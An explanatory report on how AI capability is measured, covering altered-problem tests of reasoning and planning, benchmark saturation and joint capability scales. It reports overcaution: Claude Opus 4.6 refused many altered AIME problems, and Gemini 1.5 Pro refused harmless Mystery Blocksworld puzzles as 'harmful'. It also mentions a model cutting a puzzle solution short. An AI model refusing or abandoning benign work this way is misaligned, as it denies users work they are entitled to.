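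A model that is strong in mathematics isn't necessarily as strong in other fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* compares models on indexes that combine many benchmarks. In September 2026, Astra had the highest mathematics score on record, 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

A held-out score also doesn't show whether the tasks matter. The Fourier transform result is a large advance in theory, but Maier expects it to change very little in practice. With a million samples, the logarithm is roughly 20, and replacing it with its square root would cut the number of operations by a factor of five at most. The theoretical model also ignores the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time of real programs. Bloom judged the importance of the Erdős conjectures himself, and he calls his judgement "very personal and subjective". All of these tests also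 start from a question that someone else has asked. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) than to prove them.

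## Altered problems as a test of reasoning and planning

A model may solve a new problem only because the problem closely resembles familiar ones. Testers can check for this with a perturbation test, in which they alter a problem and see whether the model still solves it. Some alterations change details that should not matter, such as names, numbers or wording. Others keep the rules but make the problem longer or more complicated in controlled steps.

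Different explanations of a model's success predict different results on altered problems. A model that has only memorized the answers will fail when the numbers change. A model that relies on knowledge of a familiar type of problem should handle new numbers and do worse only when new names hide the type. New names should have little effect on a model that uses a general method, although it may still make a mistake in a long solution.

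A drop in score shows that the model's success depended partly on something the testers changed, but the drop can have several causes. Unfamiliar wording makes a problem harder to read, and it leads people to make more mistakes too. The altered problem may be ambiguous, or the model may refuse to answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems.

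### What planning means

In the technical sense, planning means finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when that action begins and the goal is true at the end.

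In symbols, an action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where pre(a) is the set of preconditions, del(a) the facts that the action removes and add(a) the facts that it adds. A program can check any plan by applying this formula one action at a time.

Blocksworld is a standard example. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. After moving C to the table, a solver might put A on B, but it would then have to undo this step, because B can't be moved onto C while A is on top of it. The shortest plan has six actions (three lifts and three placements) and puts B on C before putting A on B.

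Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reproduces its wording, in which "craves" means "is on top of", "province" means a block is clear, "planet" means it is on the table, and "harmony" means the hand is empty. The example now starts with C craving A, and the goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
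|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The rules change in the same way. For example, a solver may attack an object only if province and planet are true of it and harmony is true. New names make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a valid sequence of actions. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems like these at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planners didn't depend on knowledge of a particular subject.

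### PlanBench from 2022 to 2024

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a benchmark for language models. The team then tested new models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The table gives the share of plans that were valid when the prompt contained no worked example.

| Model | Plain names | Mystery names | Random names |
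|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 63% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview (2024) | 98% | 53% | 37% |

The GPT-4 results come from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They concluded that the model's occasional successes probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name change)". They also gave plain Blocksworld problems to 50 people, and 78% of them found a valid plan. They did not report how people did with the misleading names, so we can't tell how much people's success rate would fall compared with GPT-4's.

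A later experiment makes unfamiliar wording a less convincing explanation. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back into ordinary Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures don't measure its planning ability, however, because it refused to attempt the Mystery problems on the grounds that they were harmful.

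OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, was a large improvement in September 2024, but its performance fell on longer problems. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each requiring at least 20 steps, it solved 24%. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54.

### Frontier models and classical planners

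*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems. It tested models on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. A later version of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with every name replaced by a random string.

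| System | Plain names | Random names | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more plain tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 13 tasks, so the two systems are roughly level overall, but they did well on different tasks. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack tasks, which involve making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini also needed far more computation than the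 planners, which usually finished within seconds on one processor core.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less than four months apart in 2025, but only GPT-5 reasons at length before answering. Much of the jump in performance between them probably comes from this change in method, which o1-preview had introduced the year before. The jump is therefore a poor measure of the rate of progress.

The study also looked for signs of recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban from its grid and pushable objects. It never recognised the other four. If its results with random names depended on recognition, its score should have dropped more in the domains it failed to recognise. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains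 and from 141 to 134 in the others. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Gemini did not depend on recognising the puzzle.

Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens. The limit may therefore have caused some of the remaining drop.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems, leaving the shortest solution to every problem unchanged. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused, and its failures came from actions that were impossible at that point in the plan or written in the wrong form. The problems were no harder in structure, so the drop must come from how the model handled the new names.

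### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known perturbation test in mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added detail that did not affect the answer. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

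| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

The small drops from new names and numbers may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drops were statistically significant for most models, but Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the test they used did not suit a comparison of two datasets. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

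The drops from irrelevant details are much too large to be chance, but some of the added details are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a student could reasonably think the question was about the food left over. People also expect the details in a school problem to matter. The kiwi mistake is harder to excuse, since the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are.

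Newer models handle these changes much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, with increasing strength. Distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The stronger models also handled most changes in format and wording.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that models were least robust to new names and numbers when they solved the problems by writing a program. A likely reason is that if a model misunderstands a problem, its program correctly calculates the answer to the wrong problem.

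### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on puzzles that were made harder in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move.

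Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every puzzle with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero with more. As the puzzles approached this difficulty, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

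Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test penalised models for not writing out very long lists of moves. But at about ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before this limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40. Stopping early to shorten an answer would not explain an illegal move.

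*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of each answer did not fully explain the failures.

*Accumulated errors.* A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

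r^(2ⁿ − 1)

With r = 0.99, the chance of making every move correctly is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the Hanoi test with randomly labelled disks, so that models could not use memorised solutions. The results fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a language model can make small mistakes without that randomness.

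In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They later dropped them, but noted that models usually failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably solve the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

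In a small experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that using one shows nothing about a model's own reasoning. They compared it to a student using software in an exam on integration.

The collapse still occurs in some 2026 models, but tools largely prevent it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6, but both collapsed at greater depths. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 50 out of 50 problems at depth 127 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49. These last scores are the relevant ones if capability means what a model can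 do when properly equipped. Shojaee and colleagues, however, asked how well a model can carry out a long procedure by itself, and the results without tools are more relevant to that question.

### Limits of a trend or evidence against it

Sceptics argue that a system that reasons should be able to follow a valid argument under any names, because changing the names doesn't affect its validity. If a model's success depends on the names, they say, it is doing something else, which Valmeekam and colleagues call "approximate retrieval". On this view, higher scores may only mean that more problems resemble the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues accordingly doubted that more training data would improve reasoning. *ACPBench Hard* reports that even the largest models it tested did badly on most of the component skills of planning, and that models lacked the basic ability to identify which actions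 are possible in a given state.

The sceptics also point out that a language model can't guarantee its plans are correct, however high its score. Fast Downward, a classical planner, does guarantee this, and it solved all 600 PlanBench problems in about a quarter of a second each.

Failure on altered problems can refute the claim that rising scores on ordinary problems reflect a general improvement in planning, though it does not refute the rise itself. Between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the best scores on plain Blocksworld rose from 35% to 63%, while scores on the Mystery version stayed below 1%. The sceptics were right to object to treating the plain scores as a measure of general planning ability.

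Since then, scores on altered problems have risen too. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its score when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which is strong evidence against the claim that language models can plan only when the words are familiar. However, PlanBench has been public since 2022, so developers may have trained their models on renamed puzzles. The random strings and tasks were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Any such training would have taught them a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one.

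The limits also differ between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models logical proofs of increasing size. Gemini 3.1's accuracy declined only slightly as the problems grew, while most other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did badly even on small ones. When the graders required complete correctness, the top three models scored 44%, 12% and 3%.

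A test that gets steadily harder can measure progress even if every model eventually fails. Testers can record the solution length at which a model succeeds half the time. Under the simple error model above, a model that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance of completing 69 moves. At 99.9%, the figure is 693. Both models would score close to zero on a puzzle of 10,000 moves, even though one can complete solutions ten times as long as the other.

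## Saturation of tests

Most benchmarks have a fixed set of items and a highest possible score, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, where testers can always add another disk. As models approach the highest score, testers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are close together but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnant. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, add that no fixed score marks saturation, because saturation depends on which models testers compare and how uncertain the scores are.

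### Why a score curve flattens

A curve can flatten while ability keeps rising at a steady rate. In a standard model of test taking, the probability of solving an item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Suppose all items are equally difficult and the best model's ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
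| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 1 point. In this model, an item's information about ability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an item that an AI system solves half the time and 0.029 for one that it solves 97% of the time. With n such items, the standard error of estimated ability is 1/√(n p(1 − p)). For 500 items, that is 0.09 units at a score of 50% and 0.26 units at 97%. Testers would need about 4,300 of the easier items to match the precision of 500 harder ones.

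Wrong answer keys can flatten the curve earlier. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores 93% has solved about 98% of the items with correct keys. A model that scores clearly above 95% must have matched some of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by memorizing the key. Experts can look for this ceiling as Ansari's team did, by checking the items that the best models still fail.

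A flat curve may also mean that progress has stopped. To find out, testers can give the same models a harder test of the same ability. If scores on the harder test keep rising, the old test caused the flat curve. If those scores are also flat, and few of the answer keys are wrong, a plateau in ability is more likely. The plateau may be temporary. In slides about their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in how models work.

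The remaining possibility is that models have mastered the ability, but a score near 100% doesn't prove it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four related variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of the groups. Occasional independent mistakes would explain most of this drop, since 0.97⁴ is about 89%. Still, anyone who needs a correct answer every time would find these models less reliable than their scores suggest.

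### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, using the scores of the top five models on each. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the highest and fifth-highest scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The study's estimate of SE is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

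The study found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. These counts depend heavily on how it calculates the standard error. It replaces the number of items with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test of 1,000 items counts as if it had 32. LiveCodeBench, with 1,000 items and a gap of 3.9 points, gets an index of 0.77. Under the usual formula, that gap is almost three standard errors and the index is close to zero, which fits Hudson's finding that LiveCodeBench still separated the best models in 2026. When the researchers used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the study's five categories, though the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

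The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench has an index value of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%, so by the study's definition it is probably stagnant rather than saturated.

The best predictors of the index were a benchmark's age and its number of items. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was a fairly consistent predictor in analyses that accounted for other features. The result for number of items is partly circular, because a test with more items has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap in scores.

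Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with open answers. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping a test secret does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so their evidence is thin, but the conclusion is plausible because models can get better at the problems even if the test is secret. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, most of which is secret, with a score of 98%.

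Most scores in the study came from models released in 2025 or earlier, and more benchmarks have saturated since. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top five models in the study scored between 83% and 88%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped the test from its main index because it was saturated.

### Harder successors

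When models saturate a test, the usual response is to build a harder one. MMLU dates from 2020 and covers 57 subjects. Leading models now score above 88% on it (Voss, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, 2026). MMLU-Pro followed in 2024 with harder questions and up to ten options instead of four, so guessing yields about 10% rather than 25%. Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025 with 2,500 questions. Its saturation index was only 0.22 in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both it and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. The company's current index uses a version of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Diamond. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that version in November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

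Each new test is likely to cost more than the last. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that an item separates the best models most effectively when its difficulty is close to their ability, so designers need ever more skilled experts to write useful items. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with difficulty, which is reasonable because few people can write and check problems at the edge of a field. The paper also argues that companies will spend too little on good tests, since most of the benefit goes to others.

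A new test also makes scores harder to compare over time. If the best score is 95% on an old benchmark and 20% on its successor, researchers can't infer a trend from the two scores without a way to put them on a common scale.

### Building tests from items that models fail

Designers often make a successor to a saturated test hard by keeping only items that current models get wrong, which exaggerates later progress. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer.

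Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easy items and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones. On its first attempt it fails about 50 easy items and 450 hard ones. If designers build a benchmark from these 500 failures, the model starts with a score of zero. On a second attempt, the same model would score

(50 × 0.9 + 450 × 0.1) / 500 = 18%

A new model with exactly the same chance of answering each item correctly would also score 18%, so the trend would begin with an 18-point gain even though capability had not improved. A model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would probably score even higher, because the designers did not choose the items based on its failures.

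Building a new benchmark from the items a model fails also concentrates items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the original keys are wrong and the model solves 90% of the items with correct keys. Out of every 100 items, it fails about 5 because the key is wrong and 9.5 because of its own mistakes. About a third of the new benchmark then has wrong keys, and a perfect model could score only about 66%. If the model solved 99% of the items with correct keys, 84% of the new benchmark would have wrong keys.

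Test designers can limit the damage from filtering items with models by running those models again and using the second result as the starting point, or by leaving them out of the trend. They can also choose items by how difficult people find them. None of these methods removes items with wrong answer keys, so experts still have to check the remaining items.

### Renewed tests and scores without a maximum

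Replacing old items regularly, as LiveBench does, delays saturation only if the new items are also harder. Another option is a score with no maximum. AA-3D, for example, has people judge interactive 3D scenes built by models and converts their judgments into ratings. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Astra 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 1271. If these ratings follow the usual Elo formula from chess, judges should prefer Astra's work about 57% of the time. Such ratings can rise indefinitely, but they are relative to the other models compared, so the same rating can mean different things in different years. The test can also saturate if judges can no longer tell two excellent scenes apart.

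A test has no fixed maximum if testers can keep lengthening its tasks, but someone has to write and check the longer tasks. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, has had to add harder ones.

### Reading how a model solved a problem

Two models that both solve every item may solve them differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether these differences reveal which model is more capable. It used transcripts (full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use) from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

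The researchers recreated saturation using past results. They tried to predict the ability of 16 open models, eight from the half-year ending in late 2025 and eight from the next, in early 2026. For each group, the seven or eight models from the preceding half-year served as references. An item counted as easy if the three best reference models had all solved it, and as hard otherwise. The researchers measured every model's ability on the hard items, then tried to predict the newer models' ability from correct transcripts on at most 100 easy items. Because every transcript was correct, the score carried no information about ability.

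The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model read two correct solutions to the same item, in both orders, and decided which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities were known, showed how strongly the judge's preferences tracked ability. If w is the share of comparisons that a new model wins against a reference model, its estimated ability is

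θ(new) = θ(reference) + log(w / (1 − w)) / k

where k is the judge's sensitivity to differences in ability. The researchers smoothed the win rates slightly and averaged the estimates over all the reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge was more reliable.

The baseline predicted that each new model would be as capable as the average reference model. The table shows the average squared error of both methods. Its last column repeats the comparison with a stricter definition that counts an item as easy only if every reference and new model solved it.

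| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judging | Judging error as a share of baseline | Same share, stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error about fivefold, which lowered the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next, and the study did not compare the judges with a forecast that extends the earlier trend. Under the stricter definition, which is closer to a fully saturated benchmark, the squared error fell only by half, and in science the judges did worse than the baseline.

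Three cheaper methods did not reliably beat the baseline. One used simple features such as length and the number of hedging words, another numerical summaries of the text, and the third had a judge rate each transcript separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, compared with $2 to $7 for separate ratings.

Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning. Hiding it raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This is a practical problem because many companies don't release their models' full reasoning. In a separate test without the full reasoning, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on coding for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

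A judge may be responding to how thorough a solution looks. In one published example, two models correctly answered a question about quantum mechanics, and the judge preferred the one that derived the result over the one that recalled it. The derivation contained an error that the judge did not notice. A developer could probably win such comparisons by training a model to write more thorough-looking solutions.

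The method failed on the first widely available reasoning models. The researchers repeated the test for early 2025, using judges and reference models from late 2024. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. Across all eight models, the judges did worse than the baseline. Anyone relying on them to track progress on a saturated mathematics test would have missed most of the jump in ability.

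Pairwise judging also needs reference models of known ability, and testers can measure that ability only with items that some of those models fail. In science, replacing the late-2025 reference models with models from 2023 raised the squared error for early-2026 models from 0.25 to 10.39. The method can therefore keep a saturated benchmark useful for a while, but testers still need new, harder items to keep it calibrated.

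## Putting different tests on one scale

A harder test separates the best models again, but it also interrupts the record of progress. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and a new benchmark is usually far too hard for older models. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was much better. Each benchmark is therefore informative only for a short period. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to link several benchmarks, which they can do if some models have been tested on more than one.

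### Joining overlapping tests

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI by treating each whole benchmark as a single item. Their formula is

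score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope of score against capability is shallower when the benchmark's questions vary more in difficulty.

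Suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 3 |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0, and the middle model's 88% gives it a capability of 2. The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. The old and new models never took the same test, but we can compare them because the middle model took both.

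The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy test. The new model would therefore beat the middle one by 7 points on the easy test (95% to 88%) and by 23 points on the hard one (50% to 27%). Someone who followed only the easy test would think that progress had slowed.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so researchers need more models that have taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced these scores. The calculation did not use release dates or training computation, so nothing in it forced newer models to receive higher capability estimates.

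The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, doesn't change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5's capability at 2.65.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs to the index. The index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page of work by the head of its capabilities tracking team.

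Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty better, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range.

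In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the calculation, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The published value is the average of that range, with a 90% interval to show the uncertainty. The calculation allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values define the scale.

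Small gaps on the index can be within the margin of error. Before the switch, Epoch AI gave o3 a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, which is wider than the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including wrong answer keys and contamination. Some of the scores come from developers, who may report only flattering ones, and many come from tests that used different scaffolds. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index would overstate how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones.

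The method has two further problems. Because each benchmark counts as one item, dividing a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain and, Ho and colleagues think, probably too high. Few models have done well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

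### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The way testers grade a task can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Chance of success on each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises by 19 points, from 80% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises by 79 points. A pass mark can have an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model whose underlying score rises smoothly with scale. If the benchmark records only whether that score is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

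This effect is central to the dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergence* (2025) quotes the definition from Wei and colleagues (2022), who called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, including multi-step reasoning and translation, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and far better beyond it. If such jumps are real, nobody can forecast these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

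Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the metrics. In one of their examples, the accuracy of GPT-3 family models appeared to rise abruptly on problems with long answers, which earned credit only if every part was right, as in the ten-step task. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that measures such as the probability of each correct token improved smoothly in the same models. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

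Later studies found jumps that smoother metrics did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams, at intermediate points in their training. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave the correct option, and by the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve markedly only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The study therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

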